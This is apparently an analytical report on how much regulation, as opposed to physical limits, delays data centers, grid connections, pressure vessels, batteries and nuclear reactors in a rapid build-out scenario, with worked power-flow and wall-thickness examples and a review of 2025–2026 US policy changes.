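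The number of moratoria is a poor measure of how much construction they delay. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data to the industry, checked individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that, of about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoria, only 2.3 gigawatts, across three projects, were likely to be late. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) explains that most of the other projects already had legal protection or didn't need the affected approval until after the moratorium ended.

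Larger estimates often measure something else. Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*, gives the $130 billion total for a single quarter, but a project's full price doesn't show how late it will be or whether it will move elsewhere. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) advertises a paid report for developers on blocked and delayed projects, which gives the firm a reason to make the problem look serious. SemiAnalysis could have the opposite bias, since it has publicly forecast a large build-out. Its audit also can't include projects that bans deterred developers from proposing, which would matter more in a scenario that needs thousands of new sites.

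A state can delay far more projects at once. New York's moratorium, which began on July 14, covers data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more and could last a year (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). Oregon has stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits to data centers until July 2027. The SemiAnalysis audit left out the pause ordered by Texas's governor, although Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to supply close to 30% of the US capacity added in 2028. That pause did not stop all permitting. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) describes 35 permitting actions that two watchdog groups found in the weeks after the order.

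Texas has since resumed approvals, but Hinojosa could stop them again in January. A pause from then until the legislative session ends on May 31 would last a little over four months. It could delay a project that needed a permit in February by most of that time, but might not delay one that needed a permit in July.

### Land-use rules and productivity

Local rules may also make construction itself slower. US factories have become much more productive since the 1930s, but homebuilding is only about as productive as it was then. NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* (2025) summarizes a working paper by D'Amico, Glaeser, Gyourko, Kerr and Ponzetto, who argue that land-use regulation is a major reason for the difference. In their account, strict rules lead to smaller projects, small projects keep building firms small, and small firms invest less in technology.

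They tested each link with different data. Census records show that building firms with more than 500 employees produce over four times as many homes per worker as the smallest firms. Property records from 167 counties, home to 51% of Americans, show that the largest 1% of projects supplied 37% of new homes in 1950–51 but only 24% in 2018–19. Metropolitan areas with stricter land-use rules, as measured by an index, had smaller and less productive construction firms.

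These are correlations, and some firms may have grown large because they were already productive. To allow for this, the researchers assume that only half of the link between size and productivity is causal. They roughly estimate that homebuilding would then be about 60% more productive if its firms were as large as those in manufacturing. The same crew could do a job in about 38% less time, although concrete would still take as long to harden.

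A forecaster shouldn't subtract 38% from the construction time of a data center, because the productivity evidence comes from homebuilding, and the companies that build large campuses are already big. Waiving zoning rules wouldn't immediately create large, well-equipped homebuilders. Robots might provide some of the missing technology sooner, but they would still be hard to use efficiently in a county that approves houses three at a time.

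### Labor rules and labor shortages

An analyst can test whether a labor rule or a labor shortage is delaying a project by imagining that 1,000 trained workers arrive at the site tomorrow. If they could start work, the project is short of workers. If the law would keep them out, a rule is at least part of the problem.

Many labor rules affect cost more than time. The Davis-Bacon Act requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay at least the local prevailing wage. This adds paperwork and often expense, but a project that costs 10% more can still open on the same day. Higher pay may even speed up the job by attracting workers. Project labor agreements, in which a developer and unions settle pay and conditions before work begins, can take time to negotiate, but the talks can overlap with design, and the agreements usually ban strikes. Most research on these rules measures cost,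 so it offers little basis for adding months to a project's schedule or removing them.

US law doesn't cap most adults' working hours but requires overtime pay for many workers after 40 hours a week. The European Union limits the average workweek to 48 hours. Under either system, a developer can keep a site open longer by hiring more crews, if enough workers are available. Local noise rules are stricter because they can close the whole site at night. In the earlier 12-month example, round-the-clock work cut the total to about five months. If the site can open for only 12 hours a day, six days a week, the project takes eight months, even if robots do all the work.

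Visa problems can delay construction. In September 2025, immigration officers detained about 475 people, most of them South Korean, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, expected a delay of at least two to three months. The plant had skilled workers on site until the raid, so visas that clearly covered their work could have prevented much of the delay.

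In other cases, a rule and a shortage are hard to separate. The chipmaker TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough people experienced in installing its equipment. Taiwan had such workers, but Arizona unions opposed visas for them. The shortage was real, and immigration policy affected how long it would last.

Licensing can also create a shortage. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so the number of licensed electricians can't rise quickly when demand jumps. The license reflects a physical limit, because bad wiring can kill people. But if a state makes an experienced electrician from elsewhere repeat an exam, some of the wait may be purely procedural.

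SemiAnalysis presents modular construction, in which factories make large sections of a data center, as a remedy for the industry's labor problem. Robots could ease that problem further, but they wouldn't remove every obstacle.

| Obstacle | Would capable robots remove it? | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trained workers | Yes, once there are enough robots | A shortage of robots |
| Prevailing wages | Yes, for work that robots do | A law requiring human crews |
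| Union agreement | Only if it allows automation | A ban on automation |
| Worker visas | Yes, for work that robots do | Limits on foreign robots |
| Limits on workers' hours | Mostly | Limits on human supervisors |
| Night noise rules | No, unless they work quietly | The same rules |
| Electrician's license | No | A licensed person must do or supervise the work |

Some bans on automation already exist. The dockworkers' contract at US East and Gulf Coast ports, which runs until 2030, prohibits fully automated terminals, although the technology works at ports elsewhere.

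Licensing rules could be a less visible limit on robots. Many states already restrict how many apprentices each licensed electrician can supervise, and they could do the same for robots. Suppose a campus needs the work of 2,000 electricians, but only 500 licensed ones are available to supervise. If each can supervise four robots that work as fast as a person, the project has all the labor it needs. With a limit of one robot each, it has a quarter of that, however many robots the developer owns.

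## Grid connection: waiting, studying and building

Even with every permit and enough electricians, a data center can't open until it has power. In the US, an average of four years passes between a developer's first request for grid power and its delivery. During that time, the developer waits for a study to begin, engineers carry it out, the parties settle who pays for any network upgrades, and crews build them. A waiver could remove much of the wait for the study and the time spent settling who pays, but very little of the construction time.

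### The four steps

Power plants and large electricity users go through similar steps to connect to the grid, usually in separate processes. In much of the United States, a regional grid operator keeps the interconnection queue for power plants, while the local utility handles requests from large users. The best data cover power plants.

A connection request can wait for years before anyone studies it. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, paused its review of new requests from 2022 until 2026, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual report *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025). Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) adds that developers who had applied in 2022 and 2023 had to reapply by April 27, 2026. PJM removed 353 projects whose developers did not.

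PJM now studies requests in batches, so a developer who misses one has to wait for the next. In September 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, refused to put a 750-megawatt project in Virginia back into the current batch. The developer estimated that missing the batch would delay the project by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*). That delay comes from PJM's timetable, since the engineering study would take the same time in either batch.

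The study produces a list of upgrades and their cost. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* gives an average connection cost of $243 per kilowatt for solar, or about $49 million for a 200-megawatt plant. For completed projects of all types, connecting cost 44% more in 2019–2023 than it had in 2014–2018. The developer can accept the cost and sign an interconnection agreement, dispute the cost, or withdraw.

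Upgrades range from a new circuit breaker to a new transmission line. Large transformers alone take more than two years to arrive, and the construction stage of California's larger grid projects averaged 4.2 years.

### What the studies compute

The main calculation, called a power flow, shows how much power each line would carry, given what every plant produces and every customer uses. Power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so operators can't just send it down the line with the most spare capacity.

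Suppose two lines, A and B, supply a city, and each can safely carry 650 megawatts. If *P* is the total power, and *a* and *b* are the two lines' reactances (their opposition to alternating current), the flow on line A is approximately

*F* = *P* · *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If line B is twice as long as line A and has twice the reactance, line A carries two-thirds of the power. The city uses 600 megawatts at its peak, and a developer wants to add a 150-megawatt data center.

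| Situation | Line A, megawatts | Line B, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Today, both lines working | 400 | 200 |
| Today, line A fails | 0 | 600 |
| With the data center, both lines working | 500 | 250 |
| With the data center, line A fails | 0 | 750 |

With both lines working, there is ample capacity for the data center, but if line A fails, line B has to carry 100 megawatts more than its limit. The wire would heat up and sag, and protective equipment might disconnect it, which would black out the city. Grid planners generally require the system to survive the loss of any single line or generator, which leaves the city only 50 megawatts to spare. A study would find that the data center needs a new line, an upgrade to an existing one, or a way to cut demand quickly when a line fails.

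A real study repeats this calculation for many possible failures at different times of year. The summer peak used to be the obvious time to check, but data centers use almost the same power all year, which makes the grid harder to run in spring and fall, as a PJM manager explained in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026).

Engineers also calculate the short-circuit current, the surge that circuit breakers must interrupt when a fault, such as a tree touching a line, connects the line to the ground. If a substation's breakers can interrupt 40,000 amperes, and a new generator would raise the worst surge from 38,000 to 41,000, the breakers need replacing even if no line is overloaded.

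The study also checks whether voltage would stay within limits after a failure, and whether the site needs equipment to control voltage. Voltage tends to fall when a long line is heavily loaded and rise when the load disappears, and equipment can fail or switch itself off at either extreme.

A dynamic stability study simulates the first seconds after a fault. Generators on an alternating-current grid have to turn in step, and the simulation shows whether the fault would push any of them out of step. It also shows whether a plant or data center would stay connected through a brief disturbance, but only if the developer has supplied an accurate model of its equipment.

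A computer can solve a single power flow in seconds, so calculation probably accounts for little of a year-long study. Engineers also have to collect data, correct models, agree on results with neighboring utilities and design the upgrades. Advanced AI could speed up much of this work without a change in the rules.

### What the queue data show

Power plants have been taking longer to go from connection request to operation. The table combines medians from Rand and colleagues, for plants completed up to 2024, with later medians from Interconnection.fyi, which supplies data to Berkeley Lab.

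| When the plants began operating | Median months since the request |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 |
| 2015 | 36 |
| 2024 | 55 |
| 2025 | 66 |
| First half of 2026 | 58 |

The 55-month figure may be too low for most of the country, because 55% of the plants it covers were in Texas, where connections tend to be faster. Berkeley Lab's 2026 edition puts the time for plants completed in 2025 at more than five years. According to the American Public Power Association, the same edition found that developers who signed an agreement in 2025 had typically waited well over three years for it.

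Counting the whole period as a wait for the grid would overstate that wait. Rand and colleagues found that plants completed in 2024 took a median of 35 months from the agreement to operation, compared with 11 months in 2007. Solar plants built in California since 2018 typically took more than four years after signing, largely because their developers were looking for buyers, seeking permits or waiting for transmission lines. Subtracting the 35 months from the 55-month median for the whole period wouldn't give the length of the study stage, because the two medians cover different sets of plants.

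Few grid-connection requests lead to a power plant. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2019, 13% was operating by the end of 2024 and 77% had withdrawn. The operating share was also 13% in the 2026 edition, which adds a year of requests. Projects also need land, permits, equipment, buyers and money, so the grid did not stop all the others.

### Speculative requests and restudies

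Developers often can't find out what a connection will cost without applying for one, so they have a reason to apply at several sites and build only at the cheapest. If 13% of requested capacity gets built, engineers have to process nearly eight gigawatts of requests for every gigawatt built.

Withdrawals also force engineers to repeat their work. Suppose the developers of four power plants share a $120 million upgrade and each expects to pay $30 million. If two withdraw, the others could owe $60 million each, unless a smaller upgrade would now be enough. Engineers have to restudy the group to find out. The new cost may lead a third developer to withdraw, and the engineers would then have to do another restudy.

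Late withdrawals do the most damage because other projects' studies already depend on the withdrawn plants. Among the 2024 withdrawals for which Rand and colleagues knew the stage, more than a third came during the final study or at the agreement stage. Even among projects with signed agreements, more than 40% of the capacity is eventually withdrawn.

Demand forecasts have a similar problem, because some of the demand they predict may never appear. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of them coming from data centers. One utility, AES Ohio, expected new customers to nearly triple its peak by 2032. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM, which had planned to buy 6,800 megawatts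 of emergency generating capacity, might need as little as 630 after utilities lowered their forecasts.

In 2023, FERC ordered grid operators to study requests in groups, charge larger deposits and require developers to control most of their site before applying. These rules should discourage speculative requests without changing what engineers check. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024, even though the 2026 withdrawals include 353 old requests that PJM removed. S&P Global finds that over 22% of queued projects now have an approved agreement, and also takes this as a sign that the reforms are starting to work.

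The reforms don't explain all of the improvement. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, finds that most of the withdrawn capacity was renewable energy or batteries, and federal policy has turned against some of those projects. The fall in the total wait from 66 to 58 months is also based on only half a year of data. Still, if better deposits and deadlines can shorten the wait, physical limits don't account for all of it.

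### What the studies guard against

On July 10, 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused several brief dips in voltage. About 60 data centers switched to their own backup power, which removed roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once. After three voltage dips within a minute, many backup systems keep a data center off the grid until someone reconnects it. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, and operators had to bring it back down.

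In a larger event two years later, on July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centers switched to on-site generators after a routine disturbance, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). It was the largest such loss of demand in PJM's history, equal to nearly two-fifths of the large computing demand it serves. PJM kept the grid running, but the event affected voltage and power flows across the eastern United States.

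The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, shows how a rise in voltage can spread. Some power plants disconnected when the voltage got too high. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, and nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Spain's government concluded that too few plants had been available to control voltage and that some had controlled it less than the rules required. The grid operator and the power companies blamed each other.

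Waiving voltage and stability checks would not remove these hazards, so the checks reflect physical limits. But these events are weak evidence that a connection study has to take years, because the plants and data centers involved were already connected, and the trouble came from how their equipment behaved and how operators ran the grid.

PJM's main response was to ask FERC in November 2026 for an equipment rule requiring large computing sites to stay connected through specified disturbances. New sites would have to comply before operating, and existing ones would get at least a year. PJM says compliance would have reduced the effects of the July event. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America, submitted its own proposal the same month.

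### Connecting first and curtailing later

Texas connects power plants without first making the grid strong enough to carry their full output at all times. When a line is full, the grid operator, ERCOT, tells some plants to produce less, a practice called curtailment. Rand and colleagues found that since 2010, plants in Texas have waited an average of 23.3 months for an agreement. Elsewhere, plants that requested a similar service, with no guarantee that the grid could always deliver their power, waited 35 months.

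Developers in Texas have also completed 22% of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2019, a higher share than in any other region. The state's strong market for new power plants may explain some of that difference.

Curtailment does not explain the whole 12-month difference. Outside Texas, plants that accepted the limited service got their agreements hardly any sooner than plants that wanted full service, which waited about 36 months. Accepting curtailment apparently saves little time if the project still has to go through the same queue. Texas runs its own process, mostly outside FERC's authority, and does not make each plant wait for a settlement over distant upgrades.

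The grid's physical limits still restrict how much power a plant can sell after it opens. In 2022, Texas curtailed about 5% of its available wind power and 9% of its available solar power. Developers can accept such losses if opening early is worth more, but each plant can sell less as more plants connect to a transmission line that is already full.

### Faster studies

Many grid operators are adopting automation and AI for connection studies, according to the American Public Power Association. In one trial at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, software took about ten days to reproduce a study that had originally taken nearly two years. This comparison probably overstates the time saved, because the software could start with data that engineers had already collected and corrected. Still, the trial suggests that calculations account for little of the time a study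 takes.

Faster studies shorten the wait for results and let engineers complete more studies. If engineers can study a batch in weeks, they can easily repeat the work whenever a developer withdraws. Developers could also test many sites before applying, which would remove one reason for speculative requests. But the software can't speed up a developer's decisions or get a state to agree to pay for a line.

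### Flexible demand

A data center can use the grid sooner if it agrees to reduce its demand when the grid is short of capacity. In the two-line example, the city could accept the 150-megawatt data center immediately if the data center reliably cut its demand by 100 megawatts whenever a line failed at peak demand. The cut would have to happen before the remaining line overheated, so the grid operator would need to test the controls.

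Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing US power systems could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption. That's more than twice the growth PJM forecast for its region by 2030. The estimate covers total generating capacity but not whether individual lines could deliver the power, so it can't replace a connection study.

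Data centers can reduce their power demand, at least on a small scale. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, software cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the quality of service acceptable. A campus with hundreds of thousands of chips may be harder to control, and some customers won't accept interruptions. Batteries or on-site generators could keep the computers running, but that would require additional equipment and, for generators, usually an air permit.

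### New federal rules for large users

FERC has been trying to let data centers draw power before grid upgrades are complete. Under PJM's old rules, a large data center that wanted full service would probably have had to wait for every necessary upgrade. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a December 2025 order created a temporary, interruptible service that data centers sharing a site with a power plant can use while crews finish the upgrades.

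On June 18, 2026, FERC extended the effort to other large users. It ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules or propose new ones within 60 days. FERC wanted them to address study procedures, cost sharing, on-site power plants, services for flexible users, and joint studies of power plants and nearby users. For PJM, it suggested defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial site that has a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and connects at more than 69 kilovolts.

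The orders did not themselves change any connection rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). But one commissioner, David LaCerte, said that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

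PJM was already working on a separate plan. Its independent market monitor had wanted large users to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. According to RTO Insider, PJM's board instead chose to let them connect if they brought new generating capacity or accepted curtailment.

FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. *Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that two small pieces survived, and *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (SEJ, 2026) reports that the decision leaves curtailment largely to the states. The engineering case for curtailing a data center does not depend on who gives the order, so this part of the delay is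 a dispute about legal authority.

The grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) describes a single study of power plants and large users that would take one year instead of two. Applicants would get early estimates and would then have to show sooner that they had the money and were ready to build. PJM would also offer large users a temporary service while crews built upgrades. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that the other operators' proposals focused on flexible demand, requirements to bring new capacity, and clearer costs.

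Combining the queues could also slow connections. *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), written for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues that PJM's plan would do so for both power plants and customers. That could happen if one data center's withdrawal forced engineers to restudy several power plants as well. PJM expects the stricter requirements to prevent this by discouraging speculative applicants. It has asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, so if the first study takes a year, there won't be a measured result before 2028.

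PJM already has a fast track for power plants that can open within three years. It accepts up to ten requests a year for two years, each for at least 250 megawatts (Howland 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). PJM had accepted four projects by mid-November. The total limit of 20 requests matters more to a post-AGI scenario than the speed of each review, because most new power plants would still have to use the ordinary queue.

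### The share a waiver could remove

| Step | What a waiver could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a study | Let ready projects start without waiting for the next batch | A backlog if engineers can't study more projects a year |
| Study | Remove duplicate reviews and allow limited service | The checks needed to prevent overloads and instability |
| Negotiation over cost | Order construction first and divide the bill later | The cost |
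| Network upgrades | Let a flexible user connect before they are finished | Making the equipment and building the lines |

For a typical power plant, changing the connection rules could plausibly save about one of the five years it now takes to get from request to operation. Texas signs agreements about 12 months sooner than other regions do for similar service, and PJM expects its proposal to save the same amount. A developer who would otherwise miss a batch, like the one in Virginia, might save another 18 months. These savings could be smaller if the project is also waiting for something else, such as turbines.

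In theory, removing every step before the agreement would save more than three years. A waiver that keeps the grid safe would save less, since even Texas takes nearly two years to reach that point. AI might shorten the remaining studies to weeks, but a scenario should count that as better engineering rather than as an effect of the waiver.

A large user could save more time by accepting interruptions to its power supply, because it wouldn't have to wait for all the upgrades. In the earlier example of a data center that takes 60 months, this would shorten the grid connection by the 18 months of upgrades. The project would still take 48 months, because the permit and site construction would then take longer than the grid connection.

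Interruptible service also works best for the first few users. The two-line city could connect a second 150-megawatt data center if both were willing to reduce their demand when a line failed. With a third, peak demand would reach 1,050 megawatts and line A would have to carry 700, exceeding its limit even with both lines working. An emergency order to keep an old power plant running wouldn't help if the plant's electricity had to come through the same two lines. The city would have to build another line, generate power locally, or cut the data centers' demand whenever the city's demand peaked.

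## Safety codes: which rules stand for physical limits

Grid connection checks are a small part of the technical rules that a factory or power plant has to meet. Engineers and regulators collect these rules in codes, which specify, for example, how thick a steel tank must be or how far apart two batteries must be. They wrote many of the rules after accidents, so builders in a scenario couldn't ignore them without causing harm, but some requirements add months to a project and prevent very little harm.

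### Judging a single rule

The same code can contain a limit that keeps a boiler from bursting and a form that nobody uses, so an analyst has to judge it rule by rule. For each rule, the analyst needs to find out what failure it prevents and what test or accident its number came from. Most numbers also include a margin, which is extra strength or distance beyond what the test showed to be necessary. The analyst also needs to know which part of complying with the rule takes time. Thicker steel may add none, but an hour-long check can add weeks if the inspector visits only once a month.

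| What the analyst finds | What could safely save time |
|---|---|
| The failure can no longer happen | Dropping the rule |
| The margin covers something engineers can now measure | Relaxing the number |
| Inspection or paperwork takes most of the time | More inspectors or faster instruments |
| The required process takes most of the time | A different process or design |

Safety margins aren't wasted strength, because they allow for corrosion, welding mistakes and variation between tanks. A test tank may burst at four times its working pressure, but the weakest of 10,000 tanks will burst at a lower pressure than the one in the laboratory. A scenario that builds ten times as many tanks will also have more weak ones.

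### Boilers and pressure vessels

In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state passed a boiler law two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915. The code now also covers pressure vessels, the closed tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure in chemical plants and many factories.

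For a cylindrical vessel, the usual formula for the minimum wall thickness is

*t* = *P* · *R* / (*S* · *E* − 0.6 · *P*)

where *P* is the pressure, *R* the inside radius and *S* the stress the code allows in the steel. For many steels, *S* is the breaking strength divided by 3.5, which is the margin. *E* depends on how much of the main welds the builder X-rays, because a weld that nobody has examined may hide a flaw.

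Suppose a vessel has a radius of one meter and a pressure of 2 megapascals, about 20 times that of the atmosphere. With a common steel that has an *S* of 138 megapascals, the code gives these results:

| Welds X-rayed | *E* | Minimum wall, millimeters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 14.6 |
| A sample | 0.85 | 17.2 |
| None | 0.70 | 21.0 |

A builder who is short of X-ray crews can skip the X-rays without a waiver by making the vessel wall 43% thicker. The code doesn't allow this for every vessel. One that holds a lethal gas, for example, needs full X-rays.

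Engineers have also reduced the margin itself, from five in the early code to four around 1950 and 3.5 in 1999, as steel became more consistent and they learned more about how it fails. With the original margin, even the fully X-rayed wall would have to be 21 millimeters thick. Designers can use an even smaller margin if they analyze stresses in more detail and meet stricter inspection rules.

The builder then fills the finished vessel with water and typically raises the pressure to 1.3 times the design limit. Water stores little energy when compressed, so a bad vessel usually leaks instead of exploding. The test takes hours, but the builder may wait longer for an independent inspector to witness it. In a scenario with thousands of new vessels a day, the number of inspectors could limit production. Hiring more inspectors, or letting each watch several tests by video, would allow more production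 without changing the test.

### Large batteries

A faulty lithium-ion cell can go into thermal runaway, in which it heats itself, gives off flammable gas and sets off the cells around it. Spacing rules keep a fire in one group of batteries from reaching the next. The main US standard, NFPA 855, has used a default gap of three feet between groups that hold up to 50 kilowatt-hours each.

A modern battery the size of a shipping container can hold 5,000 kilowatt-hours, the same amount as 100 of those groups, so nobody could build one under the default rule. Manufacturers use fire tests to justify a denser design. In the standard test, UL 9540A, engineers force a cell into thermal runaway and see whether the fire spreads through the module, then the whole unit, and then to its neighbors. In larger tests, they burn an entire container next to others. A local fire official can use the results to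 approve a gap between units that suits the product.

The default gap is therefore a cautious guess about an unfamiliar battery, and a test can replace the guess with a measurement. The measurement applies only to the design and conditions tested. A new type of cell might burn hotter, and a fire could spread farther in a strong wind than it did on a calm test day.

Fire tests delay each new product once, while reviews by fire officials delay every site. A manufacturer that sells 1,000 identical battery containers goes through a six-month test program only once, and could run it while building its factory. Testing therefore adds little delay in a scenario with a few standard designs, but if AI redesigned the battery every month, each redesign would need a new round of tests. Waiving the spacing requirement itself would mostly save land rather than time.

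### Nuclear quality assurance

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. Since 1970, its quality assurance rules, known as Appendix B, have covered the design, manufacture and testing of the parts that prevent accidents or limit their effects. An emergency pump may sit unused for decades, so a flaw might go unnoticed until the plant needs the pump. The rules therefore stand for a physical hazard, but much of the time spent complying with them goes into record-keeping. A valve of the same metal and shape as an ordinary one can take far longer to buy if the supplier has to document every step of its manufacture.

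Some nuclear paperwork seems to have added little to safety. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the NRC looked back at the two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, where the builder needed approval for many design changes. The agency now thinks some of those changes "may not have been important to safety" and that more flexibility could have reduced delays.

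In July 2026, the NRC proposed Appendix T, a simpler set of quality rules for plants that repeat an already built design without changing the safety equipment. It could remove the agency's oversight of suppliers. Building the first plant should reveal many design mistakes, but not a bad weld in the fifth plant's pump. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts who advise the NRC, reviewed the idea in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The committee found Appendix T adequate and suggested considering it for first plants too, but warned that removing so many detailed requirements this quickly could leave contradictions or create new safety problems.

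The same package would sort accidents by how often the event that starts them is expected to happen. Engineers would have to use conservative assumptions to analyze the most likely ones, down to those expected once in 10,000 years of running one reactor. They could usually ignore events rarer than once in a million years. These thresholds apply to each reactor, so the total risk depends on how many there are. An event at the 10,000-year threshold would happen about once a century across 100 reactors, but about once a year across 10,000 small ones. With that many reactors, even a one-in-a-million-year event would happen about once a century. Most such events would not release radiation, and a small reactor has less to release, but the same thresholds might not keep accidents as rare as they are now if there were thousands of reactors.

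### The dispute over low doses

US rules limit radiation from nuclear facilities to 100 millirem a year for a member of the public (about ten chest X-rays) and 5,000 millirem for a worker. Even below those limits, operators have had to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. It rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which the extra cancer risk is proportional to the dose and no dose is completely safe.

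A common estimate is that one rem causes about five extra cancer deaths per 10,000 people. That makes a year at the worker limit a risk of about 1 in 400. The trouble is that about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. If *b* is that ordinary rate and *d* the increase researchers hope to detect, they need roughly

*n* = 16 · *b* · (1 − *b*) / *d*²

people in each of two groups, one exposed and one not. For a dose of one rem, *n* is about ten million. For 100 millirem, it is about a billion. Researchers can learn more from people who received a wide range of doses, but at the lowest doses they still have to extrapolate.

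President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), said that this model lacked a sound scientific basis and told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. In July 2026, the agency proposed keeping the model and dropping ALARA. It found no accepted alternative to the linear model and no scientific consensus on a safe threshold. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than one rem, well below the annual legal limit for workers.

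The NRC argues that ALARA gives operators no clear point at which to stop reducing doses, so they feel they must use every available method, whether or not it is worthwhile. The problem is worse for designers of new reactors, who have no established practice to copy. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said they were trying to hit "a moving target" when deciding how much shielding to install, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The proposal would replace ALARA with fixed steps. Workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year would need training, and those who might receive more than 0.5 rem would need individual monitoring, according to Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026).

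Critics reply that the word "reasonably" already allows operators to stop reducing doses at some point. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants the agency to improve ALARA instead of eliminating it, and Katy Huff, a former assistant energy secretary, had expected it to clarify what "reasonable" means (McDermott 2026, *regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). A clearer version seems possible, because the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. If ten workers each receive 50 millirem a year near a pump, and another layer of concrete would halve their doses, the layer would save 10 person-rem over 40 years. That saving is worth $52,000, so the layer would be reasonable at $20,000 but not at $1 million. A designer could work this out in minutes. The NRC considered a clarification but doubted that it would permanently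 end the excessive caution.

Removing ALARA could also weaken the case for the NRC's limit of 5 rem a year for workers, which the agency had kept partly because actual doses were already below 2. International guidelines recommend an average of no more than 2 rem a year. Kathryn Higley, who heads the national radiation protection council, told McDermott that the United States may need to match the international limit if it drops ALARA. The NRC and the industry's trade association expect doses to stay low anyway, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

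Neither side has shown how many months ALARA adds to a reactor project. The NRC estimates that the whole radiation proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is small compared with the billions of dollars a large reactor can cost. The estimate leaves out benefits the agency couldn't quantify, and those from shielding decisions for new designs may be among the most important. For now, a forecaster has good reason to treat the dose limits as standing for a physical hazard, and little reason to expect that dropping ALARA would speed up projects much.

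### US licensing reform

The 2025 order also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor. To discourage delay, it capped the hourly fees the agency can charge. The order blames the NRC for the fact that only two reactors approved since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Weak growth in electricity demand and high construction costs also deterred utilities from building reactors.

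Vogtle gives a rough idea of how much time the limit could save. The company applied for its license in March 2008 and got it in February 2012, and the first of the two reactors began commercial operation in July 2023. A decision after 18 months would have cut at most about 28 months from a total of more than 15 years, and less if other preparations had still delayed the start of construction.

Some of the changes are purely procedural. Hearings on disputed applications often took years, partly because they waited for the NRC's technical staff to finish their review. Under a rule completed in October 2026, the hearing starts as soon as the agency accepts a dispute for argument. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the agency aims to finish most hearings in about a year. Applicants must still meet the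 same safety standards, so the time saved comes from letting the hearing overlap with the staff review.

Other changes depend more on judgment. In November, the NRC narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to novel or safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This saves time on familiar designs but requires someone to decide correctly which issues are familiar.

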